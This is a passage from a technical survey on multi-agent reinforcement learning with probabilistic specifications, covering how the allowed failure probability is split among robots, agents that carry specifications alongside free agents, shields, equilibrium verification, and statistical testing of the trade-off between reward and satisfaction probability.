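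The required probabilities also stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments measure how much reward is lost by decentralising but not how much is lost by raising p. The rewards suggest that the second loss was close to zero. In the one-goal task on the 4 × 4 grid, no pair of robots could earn more than 31, which is 1 for the first step in their common starting cell and 2 for each of the other 15. The centralised team earned 30.95. On every other grid, it also came within 0.05 of the maximum. The specifications hardly conflicted with the reward, so these tests can't show how well the method performs when satisfying the specification means giving up a lot of reward. They also don't test how the allowance is divided between the robots. In the one-goal task, both robots received 0.1, although one moved as intended with probability 0.9 and the other with only 0.8.

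### Changing the shares during training

An agent that is still learning doesn't yet know its reward–probability curve, so the designer cannot compute the best split in advance. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, revise the split as training proceeds. They divide a team task into contracts, each covering one event such as pressing a particular button. A contract sets a time limit and a required probability of success, and any agent able to meet it can take it on. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

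1. Choose an agent and a required probability for every contract, so that together they reach the team's target with the smallest total improvement over current performance.
2. Train the policies that fall furthest short of their requirements.
3. Estimate each policy's probability of success again.

Once a policy has used up its training budget, the algorithm sets its requirement to the success rate it has reached, and the other contracts have to make up the difference. Suppose three events must all succeed, with a target probability of 0.95. An equal division requires 0.983 for each. If one policy stops improving at 0.97, the other two each need about 0.990. The only reward here is for completing the task, and the algorithm divides the allowance for failure to reduce training, whereas the equal-price rule divides it to preserve reward.

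In the main example, a king, a knight and a rook, moving as in chess, press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Two sequences of gates lead to the throne. After 0.94 million training steps, the king's estimated success rate was 0.01 on its first plate and 0.55 on reaching the throne, while the contracts required at least 0.97. The algorithm switched to the other sequence and gave several of its plates to different pieces. By 2.75 million steps, the six events in the plan had estimated success rates between 0.98 and 1.00, and the product of these rates was 0.96.

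On three other cooperative tasks, the trained teams succeeded in all final evaluations, with five training runs per task. In short timing tests, three comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long as Klukas and Neary's method. But those methods trained neural networks, while Klukas and Neary used tables of values, so the contracts may explain little of the difference.

The required probabilities in these contracts are training targets, not guarantees. The algorithm estimates each success rate from 128 test episodes with sampled starting states, although the contract applies to the worst starting state. Even 128 successes in 128 episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 0.977, and a team whose task requires six events at that rate would succeed with a probability of only 0.87. The team's target is a fraction of the best possible discounted return, not a success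 probability. This is conservative in the planning model because discounting can only lower a plan's score. A team that reaches 95% of the best return in the model must complete the task at least 95% of the time, but this result depends on the estimates used in the model, which are the weak point.

### Certified bounds without the joint state space

Some team specifications cannot be divided into one formula per agent. For example, "Drone 1 may enter its zone only after drone 2 has reached its own" concerns the order of two agents' actions, so δ cannot be split between separate specifications for each drone. The usual approach is to compute the satisfaction probability from every joint state, which requires a table of 10²⁴ entries for eight agents with 1,000 states each.

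*Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (Wang, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the table for agents that move independently. Each agent chooses its actions from its own state and the state of the shared automaton. The probability that the team follows a given path through the automaton is then a product with one factor per agent, so each path needs only 8 × 1,000 numbers. The satisfaction probability is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in acceptance. The method stores these paths as a tree and drops those with very small probabilities. Dropping paths can only lower the total, so the result is a certified lower bound. If the designer knows the transition probabilities only within limits, the method uses the least favourable values.

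One test of the tree method used two drones that had to reach their zones in order, and treated each drone's two coordinates as separate agents. With the finest grid, the average certified bound was 0.414, and the computation took 87 MB of memory and 130 seconds. A method that works on the joint state space needed 17 GB and almost 47 hours but certified only 0.027, because it was limited to a much coarser grid. In simulation, however, the joint method's controller succeeded in 56% of runs, compared with 45% for the tree method. Refining the grid raised the tree method's bound from 0.146 to 0.414 but did not improve its controller, which succeeded in 47% of runs on the coarsest grid. A low certified bound may therefore be due more to a coarse calculation than to a bad policy.

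With only two agents, the joint methods certified probabilities of up to 0.82 on a parking task, while the tree method reached 0.65 because its agents could not react to each other. The number of paths in the tree method can also grow exponentially with the length of the run, and the method can express collision avoidance only conservatively, by assigning regions to agents. It does not maximise a separate reward, so in the constrained problem it would be used to check whether a team policy meets the required probability.

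*Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to identical agents and specifications that count them, such as "eventually at least half the agents are in the target region". Identical agents often have identical factors, which the method stores only once. For two specifications, memory and running time grew roughly in proportion to team size between 3 and 18 agents. Specifications with intermediate thresholds are harder because more combinations of agents can satisfy them. In a team of 18, only one combination satisfies "all 18 are in the region", but 155,382 satisfy "at least nine are".

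Requiring only a minimum number of agents to succeed can also lower the success probability each agent needs. If all ten agents must succeed with a joint probability of 0.90 and their failures are independent, each needs a success probability of about 0.99. If the mission can tolerate one failure, about 0.946 is enough.

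## Teams in which some agents carry specifications and others only maximise yield

In many shared environments, only some agents carry specifications. A hauler may have to avoid collisions with a required probability, while a harvester in the same field is a free agent, which has no specification and maximises only its own reward, here the amount it collects. The harvester's choices can still determine whether the hauler's specification holds, so V(p) depends on what the designer can assume about the harvester.

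### What V(p) means when one agent is free

π is the policy of the agent with the specification, ρ is the policy of the free agent, and R is their total reward.

**One planner controls both agents.** The planner chooses π and ρ together:

V(p) = sup over π and ρ of E[R], subject to Pr(φ) ≥ p.

This is an ordinary team problem. The planner can order the harvester to give way whenever that protects the hauler with the least loss of yield.

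**The free agent follows a known policy ρ₀.** The free agent is then part of the environment. The probability of moving from s to s′ when the constrained agent takes action a is an average over the free agent's actions b:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ_b ρ₀(b | s) P(s, a, b, s′).

The supremum is now over π alone, and all the single-agent methods apply, provided the state includes any memory ρ₀ has. The guarantee depends on how accurately the designer knows ρ₀.

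Suppose the constrained agent commits to π, and the free agent then chooses the ρ that earns it the most. If several responses earn it the same amount, they may differ in how often the specification fails, so a cautious designer has to require that the specification hold with probability at least p under all of them. The argument that V is concave can also fail, because it assumes that mixing two policies averages their outcomes. This is true if the free agent learns which policy was drawn before it responds. Otherwise it responds to the mixture as a whole and may choose a response it wouldn't choose against either policy alone.

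A designer who trusts none of these assumptions can treat the free agent as an adversary:

V_adv(p) = sup over π of min over ρ of E[R], where Pr(φ) ≥ p must hold for every ρ.

The satisfaction guarantee then holds whatever the free agent does, but the reward guarantee is only a lower bound and may be far below what the team actually earns. In every case, the value is at least V_adv(p) and at most the value under joint planning. The assume-guarantee method is less pessimistic because each partner guarantees that it will meet its own requirement. A free agent gives no such guarantee, so the minimum is taken over every policy available to it. If the harvester could park across the hauler's only route to the depot, no positive probability of delivery could be guaranteed against an adversary, although a real harvester may have no reason to park there.

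### Ten rounds in a shared lane

Suppose the harvester earns 3 per round in a lane that it shares with the hauler and 2 per round elsewhere. In each shared round, the hauler has a 0.02 chance of violating its specification unless it waits. Both agents fix their choices for all ten rounds in advance. The yield is the harvester's total earnings minus 1.5 for each round in which the hauler waits.

With k shared rounds in which the hauler does not wait, the satisfaction probability is 0.98ᵏ. This is 0.817 for ten rounds, 0.904 for five and 0.960 for two. In the last two rows of the table, one more round without waiting would push the probability below the required level.

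| Required probability | Unprotected rounds allowed | Yield with joint planning | Yield with a free harvester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 22 | 18 |

A joint planner protects a round by sending the harvester elsewhere, which reduces the reward by 1. A free harvester stays in the lane because it earns more there, so the hauler has to protect the round by waiting, which reduces the reward by 1.5. The total loss caused by the requirement is therefore 50% larger when the harvester is free.

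Suppose the harvester is known to use the lane only in odd-numbered rounds. At a required probability of 0.90, the hauler never needs to wait and the yield is 25. At 0.95, it waits in three of the five shared rounds and the yield falls to 20.5. But if the harvester abandons its schedule and uses the lane in every round, a hauler that planned for 0.90 and never waits satisfies its specification with a probability of only 0.817.

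Treating the harvester as an adversary requires no more waiting than treating it as self-interested, because the most dangerous thing it can do is use the lane in every round, which a self-interested harvester would do anyway. But the guaranteed yield is much lower, because an adversarial harvester could work elsewhere while the hauler waited unnecessarily, leaving a yield of 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 at a required probability of 0.90.

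### Who pays for the requirement

At a waiting penalty of 0.5, waiting lowers the yield less than moving the harvester does, so a joint planner would keep the harvester in the lane and make the hauler wait, as happens when the harvester is free. In both cases, the yield is 27.5 at a required probability of 0.90 and 26 at 0.95. The table shows how the loss is divided at 0.95.

| Waiting cost | Harvester | Harvester's loss | Hauler's loss | Total loss |
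|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | follows the joint plan | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.5 | free | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | follows the joint plan | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | free | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A harvester that carries no specification never gives up yield to reduce the risk, even when it could remove the risk with a smaller loss than the hauler. A designer who looked only at the harvester's yield would see 30 at every required probability and might conclude that the requirement did not reduce yield at all.

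Payments between the agents can remove the extra loss. At a waiting cost of 1.5, the hauler could pay the harvester 1.2 for each round it stays out of the lane. The harvester would then earn 3.2 instead of 3, and the hauler would save 0.3. Alternatively, the designer could make the harvester cover the hauler's waiting costs. The harvester would then leave the lane when waiting costs 1.5 and stay when it costs 0.5, both of which are efficient. Both rules give the joint planner's yield, but the hauler bears the cost under the first and the harvester bears it under the second.

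### One planner and one ordered task

In their work on partially observable and multi-agent processes, Kalagarla and colleagues tested a team in which only one agent has a task. Two agents move along lanes, some of them one-way, on a 5 × 15 grid. Agent A₁ earns 1 for every step it spends at its goal a. Agent A₂ earns 1 for every step at b or c, and must visit both in an order chosen at random at the start and known only to A₂. The specification also forbids collisions and leaving the lanes, so it restricts A₁ too.

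If A₂ must visit c first, it then takes a one-way lane straight to b. If it must visit b first, it has to take a longer route to c through a, the cell where A₁ earns its reward. The agents see each other's positions, so A₁ can step aside. One planner chose both policies, using the primal-dual solver with a weight bound of 50. With a required probability of 0.70, the team reached a probability of 0.72 and a reward of 1.59.

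Kalagarla and colleagues do not report a run without the specification, so the yield lost to it is unknown, but a rough upper limit can be estimated from the grid. A reward of 1 per step would add up to far more than 1.59 over a long run, so that figure is presumably a discounted average per step, with a maximum of 2. A₁ needs at least 7 moves to reach a, and A₂ needs at least 16 to reach either of its goals. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two could earn at most 0.99⁷ + 0.99¹⁶ = 1.78, so the loss would be no more than 0.19, or 11%. Each step that A₁ spends away from a lowers the average by less than 0.01, so giving way should account for very little of the loss.

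The failures may also have little to do with the conflict at a. The agents' moves are deterministic in this experiment, but Kalagarla and colleagues interpret a discount factor of 0.99 as a 1% chance that the run ends at each step. A₂'s tour takes at least 20 moves in one order and 26 in the other, so if both orders are equally likely, even a perfect team would finish in time in about 79% of runs. Runs that ended too soon would then account for most of the observed 28% failure rate.

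### Letting a coordinator decide who is free

An agent may carry a specification at some times and only maximise yield at others. In *Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty*, Lin and Tron (2025) divide time into episodes, and a coordinator decides before each one which robots serve tasks and which pursue their own reward. Each task has a formula in time-window temporal logic, a language for finite runs with built-in deadlines, and a required probability of satisfying it. For example, a robot may have to collect material from a warehouse, take it to a processing station and deliver it to a site, with at most 15 steps for each leg.

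Let x_ik be the probability that the coordinator gives task k to robot i, and s_ik a lower bound on the probability that the robot then completes it. The task succeeds if at least one robot completes it. The coordinator maximises the expected total reward subject to

1 − Π_i (1 − x_ik s_ik) ≥ p_k for every task k.

Suppose two robots each complete a task with probability 0.8 and the required probability is 0.90. The coordinator could independently assign each robot to the task with probability 0.855, which leaves 0.29 robots free on average. Always assigning one robot and assigning the other with probability 0.625 also meets the requirement, and leaves 0.375 robots free on average. The even split frees fewer robots because it sometimes sends both and sometimes neither.

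The constraint is not convex, so a numerical solver may miss the best allocation or fail to find an acceptable one even when one exists. Lin and Tron claim their guarantee only for episodes in which the solver finds a solution, and with high confidence rather than certainty, because the success rates are estimates. The robots start with cautious bounds on these rates, based on an overestimate of how often they move in the wrong direction. After 40 attempts at a task from the same starting state, a robot replaces the bound with the lower end of a 99% confidence interval calculated from its own record.

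The main simulation had four drones, four ground robots and four tasks, two with a required probability of 0.90 and two with 0.70. In 20 runs of 2,000 episodes each, success rates exceeded the requirements with both kinds of bound. With the bounds learned from experience, success rates were closer to the requirements, fewer robots were assigned to tasks and the reward was higher.

| Robots | Reward available when free | Share of episodes spent free |
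|---|---|---|
| Drones 1 and 2 | 5 per step in a monitored area | 95% and 96% |
| Drones 3 and 4 | 1 per step in the same area | 24% and 26% |
| Ground robots 5 to 8 | 1 per step at a station | 44% to 59% |

The shares add up to about 4.5 of the eight robots being free in an average episode. The robots that lost least by doing the work did most of it, as would happen under a joint plan in the harvester example. The shares for the ground robots varied by more than 30 percentage points between repetitions. Robots 5 and 6 together spent 93% of one robot's time on the first task, which suggests that in each repetition one of them did most of the work and the other was mostly free.

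The method scales well. With 48 robots, the coordinator needed less than 0.4 seconds per episode. However, Lin and Tron assume that robots do not affect one another, and leave collision avoidance to separate software. A free drone in their model therefore cannot endanger a working one. The experiment shows how to choose which agents carry the requirement, but it does not address the harvester's effect on the hauler.

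### How shielded agents changed unshielded ones

A shield is a component that corrects an agent's choice of action before the agent carries it out. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put shields on some members of a group and left the others to maximise reward. Their shield changes the probability of each action to

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

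where P(safe | s, a) is the probability that action a is safe, according to rules written by the designer, and P_π(safe | s) is its average under the original policy.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose an action that is safe with probability 0.9 or one that is safe with probability 0.3. The shield changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the probability of a safe step from 0.60 to 0.75. Chatterji and Acar prove that the shielded policies are at least as safe as the originals in every reachable state, but this doesn't guarantee a specific level of safety, and a designer who needs 0.90 has no parameter for setting it.

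The comparison also concerns single steps, and improvement in each state does not guarantee improvement over a run, because the action that is safest now may lead to a state where every action is dangerous. As with a cost limit on each step, a high score per step can mean little for a whole run. At the mean safety of 0.95 in one of the 200-step games, a run would have about a 0.00004 chance of containing no violation if violations were independent. The exception is a shield that rates all actions but one as completely unsafe, since the agent is then certain to take the remaining action.

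"Safe" in these experiments mostly means cooperative. In a grid version of the game known as the stag hunt, an agent earns 2 by harvesting a plant alone. If two agents reach the stag together, each earns 10, while an agent that tries alone loses 2. The weak shield promotes hunting only when both agents are near the stag. The strong shield also sends agents towards the stag and makes them wait for a partner. With two agents, the averages per episode were:

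| Shield on both agents | Plants harvested | Joint hunts | Failed solo hunts | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The restriction raised reward here because the unshielded agents had settled for plants and were far from the best joint policy. The rule that V never rises with p still holds, because V is the best achievable reward, not the reward a learning algorithm happens to find.

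To test partial shielding, Chatterji and Acar used groups of five agents and varied the number of shielded agents from zero to five. They also varied whether the agents had separate neural networks during training, shared the network that estimates future reward, or shared both that network and the one that chooses actions. They did five training runs for each setting.

One test was a public goods game. Agents decide whether to put money into a pot, which is multiplied by a random factor f and divided equally among them. With five agents, each coin contributed returns f/5 to the contributor and f to the whole group, so when f is between 1 and 5, contributing helps the group but costs the contributor money. The shield made its agents always contribute. When the average f was in this range, groups with more shielded agents cooperated more and earned more reward. Agents that shared both networks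 cooperated at least as much as agents in the other arrangements with the same number of shields.

Shielded agents contribute every time by construction, so average cooperation would rise with their number even if the other agents behaved the same. When one arrangement produces more cooperation than another with the same number of shielded agents, the additional cooperation must come from the unshielded agents.

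With an average factor of 0.5, the pot loses half of what goes into it. As more agents were shielded, cooperation still rose and the group's reward fell. Sharing both networks again produced the most cooperation, even though contributing reduced the unshielded agents' own rewards. An unshielded agent in this game gains nothing extra from contributing when others do, which suggests that shared training spread the behaviour.

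Results in the grid stag hunt were similar. Joint hunts increased with the number of strongly shielded agents under every arrangement. With only two of the five agents shielded, the group that shared both networks already hunted together clearly more often than the other groups and followed the shield's rules more closely. It also had the most failed solo hunts and, with more shields, the highest reward. But sharing alone did not produce cooperation. When no agent had a shield, the groups that shared both networks performed worst, with almost no joint hunting and very little reward.

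Unlike the public goods game, the stag hunt gives an unshielded agent a selfish reason to change, since a willing partner makes hunting worthwhile. Such a change in incentives could affect a harvester that someone else built and trained, but shared networks could not. An agent that acts against its own reward because it shares a network with constrained agents is also no longer free in the sense used here.

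### Whether a specification holds when players follow their own payoffs

If no one can train or command the free agents, the designer can ask what will happen when every agent acts in its own interest. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Rational verification is the problem of checking whether a specification holds in such equilibria.

In an endless version of the lane example, suppose the hauler can block the lane at no cost and its own payoff never changes. The hauler could threaten to block the lane forever if the harvester enters. The harvester then has no reason to enter, since a single payoff of 3 would not raise its long-run average of 2. In this equilibrium, the agents never share the lane. But in another equilibrium, the hauler never blocks the lane and the harvester is always in it. Whether the specification "holds in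 equilibrium" therefore depends on whether the designer requires it to hold in at least one equilibrium or in all of them.

In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) study whether at least one equilibrium satisfies the specification. Their proofs use threats like the hauler's. When players have temporal goals, a run can occur in equilibrium if, for each player that misses its goal, the others can still block that goal when the player deviates. How hard the problem is depends on what the players want and how the designer writes the specification. GR(1) is a restricted part of LTL for formulas of the form "if these events recur forever, then so do those".

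| What players want | Specification | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LTL goals | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) goals | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) goals | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Long-run average reward | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average reward | GR(1) | NP-complete |

In the last two rows, all the agents are free agents and only the designer has a specification. Replacing the players' LTL goals with long-run average rewards lowers the complexity from doubly exponential time to polynomial memory. These games are deterministic, so a single run either satisfies the specification or violates it, and there is no satisfaction probability.

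Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, treats rational verification as the stronger requirement that a given strategy enforce the property against every rational response. If no rational response exists, however, any strategy passes this test. This can happen with long-run average rewards when the equilibria exclude empty threats, so for these rewards Brice requires the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible. The resulting problem is P^NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it if it can call a procedure that solves NP problems.

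Chance makes equilibrium analysis much harder. Brice notes that if players in a stochastic game maximise expected payoffs and may randomise, no algorithm can decide in general whether some equilibrium gives every player a payoff within stated limits. A required probability can act as such a limit, so this is a serious obstacle to computing V(p) for self-interested agents. With a fixed number of rounds, the game is finite and the question becomes decidable, although the computation may still be impractical.

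### Learning strategies that are stable and meet a threshold

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies systems with a fixed number of steps and unknown transition probabilities. Each agent has an LTLf formula and a required probability, and its payoff is the probability of satisfying its own formula. The paper seeks an equilibrium at which one chosen agent meets its requirement. The other agents also try to satisfy their formulas, but they need not reach their required probabilities.

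The method converts the formulas to automata and trains the agents together in the product model. It then tests stability by freezing all agents but one and training that agent further to see whether it can gain. It tests the requirement by running the final strategies in fresh episodes and calculating a confidence interval for the satisfaction probability. With 1,000 episodes, the 95% interval extends 0.043 on either side of the estimate. The method certifies a required minimum only if the lower end of the interval reaches it.

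In one of the eight test games, a guard must catch an intruder with probability at least 0.30. Whatever the guard does, the intruder can keep that probability down to about 0.13. Adalat and colleagues count a strategy as stable if no agent can gain more than 0.05 by changing it, so the probability of capture is at most 0.18 in any stable outcome, and more training cannot raise that limit. A planner that controlled both agents could presumably make the intruder walk into the guard, so the same required probability can be feasible under joint planning but impossible when the other agent follows its own interest.

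Adalat and colleagues report results for the best-performing agent in each game. Estimated satisfaction was above 0.9 in six games, and 0.82 and 0.50 in the other two. In seven games, the lower end of the average interval was above the required probability, and gains from further training totalled less than 0.05. The exception was a game about harvesting apples, where the interval started at 0.774, below the required 0.80, and the gains totalled 0.206. The stability test relies on limited training, which can miss better responses, so a low score is evidence of stability but not proof.

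Adalat and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm Nash-Q converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions. In the experiments, it finished on the simplest game but timed out after 96 hours on all the others. An agent without a specific objective receives a formula that is always true, so every strategy gives it the same payoff. This does not describe a harvester that maximises yield, so the method would need to use a reward as the harvester's payoff to cover the lane example.

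### Guarantees against everything the others might do

Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, returns to the adversarial case and asks whether a group of agents has a single joint strategy that guarantees both a temporal formula and a minimum long-run average reward, whatever the other agents do. The formula and the reward must be checked together, because a robot at a fork may be able to follow a rule forever only on one branch and earn an average reward of 1 only on the other.

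In one example, two robots must keep serving two production lines. They carry each pallet together, so both must choose the same loading bay. Other traffic can block their aisle and send them into a recovery state, but the aisle is always clear for the next attempt. Each delivery adds 4 to the total reward of the line it serves, and each recovery subtracts 1 from both lines' totals. If the traffic blocks the aisle at every opportunity and the robots alternate between the bays, each line gains 4 − 2 = 2 every six steps, an average of 1/3 per step. No strategy can guarantee both lines a higher average. If the traffic never blocked the aisle, the same alternation would give each line an average of 1 per step, three times what the robots can guarantee against hostile traffic.

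The robots also need memory to guarantee that they serve both lines forever, but they only need to remember which bay they served last. When only one average reward must meet a minimum, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is checking the temporal requirement alone. With several averages, as in the warehouse, the complexity is the same if strategies have finite memory and remains open if they can use unlimited memory. Najib's games are deterministic and the formula must hold on every run, so the results cover only sure satisfaction, not how much more reward the group could guarantee if it accepted a small probability of failure.

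## Measuring and reporting the trade-off

A single result, such as an expected reward of 8.67 at a required probability of 0.90, does not tell a reader how much reward the requirement took away or how much a stricter one would take. To judge a reported trade-off, the reader needs:

- Results for several required probabilities, with the probability each policy achieved beside the one required. A method can miss its target, or exceed it and lose reward needlessly.
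- The best expected reward without the specification, and the satisfaction probability that comes with it. The trade-off starts there.
- The highest achievable satisfaction probability, which shows how close a requirement is to being impossible.
- The length of a run, because small risks at each step add up.
- The permitted policies. At a required probability of 0.90, the delivery robot loses 13% of its reward if it may mix routes and 20% if it may not.
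- Whether reward continues after a violation, because failed runs may earn part of what a looser requirement seems to gain.

### Five summaries of one curve

For the delivery robot with fast, middle and safe routes, a sweep gives these results:

| Required probability | Achieved probability | Expected reward | Reward lost | Price per percentage point since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 10 | | |
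| 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.67 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 8 | 20% | 0.13 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 7 | 30% | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 6 | 40% | 0.50 |

Readers can calculate the other summaries from a table, but a table does not show how reward changes between its rows. Without the row for 0.95, the robot would seem to lose 0.24 units of reward per percentage point between 0.90 and 0.97, a slope that no part of the curve has.

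A Pareto plot of expected reward against satisfaction probability shows the corner at 0.95. The lines between its points represent mixed policies, so a plot for an operator who must commit to one route should show separate points or steps instead. Very strict requirements are hard to read from a plot. On an axis from 0 to 1, the range from 0.99 to 0.999 takes up less than 1% of the width, although the probability of failure falls tenfold across it.

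The percentage of reward lost is easy to understand, but it depends on where the reward scale starts. If the robot also received a fixed fee of 10 per run, the loss at 0.90 would fall from 13% to 7%, even though the robot would still give up 1.33 units. Dividing the loss by the difference in reward between the two ends of the curve avoids this problem. The robot loses 33% of that difference at 0.90 and 75% at 0.97, with or without the fee.

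The expected reward lost per percentage point of required probability helps a designer decide whether to tighten or relax a requirement slightly, but it doesn't show the total loss. At a required probability of 0.97, the loss is 0.50 units per percentage point, while the robot has already lost 3 units in total.

The area under the curve summarizes the trade-off in one number. Between required probabilities of 0.80 and 0.99, the area is 1.63, which corresponds to an average reward of 8.58. This average is of limited use to a designer, who has to meet one specific required probability. Starting the range at zero would add another 8 to the area, all from requirements too low to reduce the robot's reward.

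Area is more useful for comparing algorithms on the same problem. D'Argenio and colleagues use hypervolume, which generalises area to any number of objectives, because a set of achievable results that strictly contains another always has a larger hypervolume. But hypervolume depends on an arbitrary reference point. If an algorithm misses the middle route and returns a straight line between the fast and safe ones, its area is 1% too small when measured from zero reward and zero probability, but 22% too small when measured from a reward of 6 and a probability of 0.80.

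D'Argenio and colleagues also calculate the smallest factor by which an algorithm's results would have to improve, in every objective at once, to cover the true curve. For the algorithm that misses the middle route, this factor is only 1.04, even though the algorithm would earn 6.84 instead of 8 at a required probability of 0.95. The factor can be this small because it also scales the satisfaction probability, and dividing 0.95 by 1.04 raises the failure probability from 0.05 to about 0.09. The factor also reflects only the worst point, so an algorithm can improve everywhere else without changing it.

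### How many runs are enough

If the model is known, a planner can calculate the satisfaction probability. A tester who has only simulations or field trials must allow for chance. A policy with satisfaction probability p completes n independent runs without a violation with probability pⁿ. To support a claim of at least p at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs to bring pⁿ down to 0.05. A single violation raises the number considerably:

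| Probability to support | Runs needed with no violation | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The optimal policy will usually fail such a test. Where the requirement reduces the reward, the optimal policy satisfies the specification with exactly the required probability, so it would pass at most one time in twenty, however many runs the tester performs. A designer who needs statistical support for the claim has to aim for a higher probability and give up some reward.

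Suppose tests must show that the delivery robot satisfies its specification with a probability of 0.95. If the designer plans for 0.97, the expected reward falls from 8 to 7, and roughly 630 runs give an 80% chance of passing. Planning for 0.96 lowers the reward only to 7.5, but the same chance of passing requires roughly 2,700 runs. The designer is therefore trading reward against the number of test runs as well as against safety.

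Small samples also leave a policy's position on the curve uncertain. Ninety successes in 100 runs give an estimated satisfaction probability of 0.90, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94. The delivery robot's best expected reward falls from 9.60 to 8.13 across that interval. A policy that appears to earn more than the maximum possible at 0.90 may therefore have a true satisfaction probability below 0.90.

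Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, warn that for some probabilities the Wilson interval misses the true value more often than its confidence level allows. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which never exceeds the allowed miss rate and here runs from 0.82 to 0.95. Estimating any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs with the Clopper–Pearson interval, compared with 18,445 with the widely used Okamoto bound.

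A tester who recalculates the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough loses the guarantee, even with a Clopper–Pearson interval, because the width depends on the results so far. Budde and colleagues found ten tools that let users set a target precision for probabilities. Only two had a sound default method, and PRISM was not one of them. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to remain valid whenever the tester stops.

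Expected reward can be harder to estimate than satisfaction probability, because a rare, very large reward may account for most of the mean. In one test by Budde and colleagues, such a reward occurred about once in 1,000 runs. With samples of 500 runs, the standard 95% confidence interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time, which is about the chance that a sample includes the large reward.

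A guarantee requires known limits on the reward of a run. If the reward always lies between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 1.36 for 100 runs and 0.43 for 1,000. The margin for 100 runs is as large as the reward the delivery robot loses when the required probability is 0.90. Budde and colleagues prefer the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of rewards. Its interval for the mean is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

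### Choosing and testing on the same runs

Suppose a designer tests 100 policies on 100 runs each, and every policy has a true satisfaction probability of 0.90. The best-scoring policy will more likely than not succeed in at least 97 runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 97 successes runs from 0.91 to 0.99, which excludes the true value. The interval is valid for a policy chosen before the test, but the designer chose this one for its high score, which was due to chance.

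A required probability makes the problem worse because the designer picks the highest-reward policy among those that seem safe enough. The delivery robot's fast route fails in one run out of five, but if the robot tries each route only 20 times, the fast route has a 21% chance of succeeding at least 18 times. It would then appear to meet a requirement of 0.90, and the designer would choose it for its reward of 10.

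The designer can avoid this bias by testing the chosen policy on fresh runs, or by using a higher confidence level for every candidate so that all the intervals are likely to be correct together. With 100 candidates and an overall error rate of 5%, each interval can have an error rate of at most 0.05%.

Using fresh runs requires far less simulation than correcting for the number of candidates, because only one candidate needs fresh runs, while the correction adds runs for every candidate. D'Argenio and colleagues make this point with a million repetitions of a coin-tossing experiment, but they overstate the difference. They calculate that correcting for a million candidates would take a million times as many runs per candidate. Under the Okamoto bound they use, the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the factor is about 4.7 at 95% confidence.

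### Estimating the curve by sampling policies

D'Argenio and colleagues estimate whole trade-off curves by simulation, representing each deterministic policy by a 32-bit number. When a simulated run reaches a state with several available actions, a hash function combines this number with the state to select an action. The same policy therefore always selects the same action in a given state, and the computer doesn't have to store the choices.

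The method has four steps:

1. Draw random policy numbers and simulate each policy, estimating all the objectives from the same runs.
2. Discard policies that look worse than another in every objective, and spend the remaining runs on the others or on new policies.
3. Simulate the surviving policies again with fresh runs, and calculate confidence intervals that are all likely to hold together.
4. Take the least favourable end of every interval, and connect the resulting points by mixing policies.

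With the stated confidence, every point on the resulting curve is achievable by some policy, so the curve is a lower bound on V. A finite sample of policies cannot provide an upper bound, because the method may not have drawn the best policy.

A lower bound on reward can make the reward lost to the requirement look smaller or larger than it is. If the method found only the delivery robot's safe route, it would report a reward of about 6 at every required probability up to 0.99, and the requirement would seem to reduce reward by nothing. If it found the fast and safe routes but missed the middle one, the loss would seem to be 0.21 per percentage point throughout. The true rate of loss is lower than that below 0.95 and more than twice as high above it.

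D'Argenio and colleagues compared their curves with results from exact tools or, for some models, with curves known from the model's construction. The ranges below cover different algorithms and settings. A factor of 1 means the method found the complete curve.

| Model | States | Exact tool | Sampling | Improvement factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small treasure hunt with random accidents | 2,210 | 0.5 s | 1.7–3.5 s | 1.00–1.07 |
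| Larger treasure hunt without accidents | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.30–18.7 |
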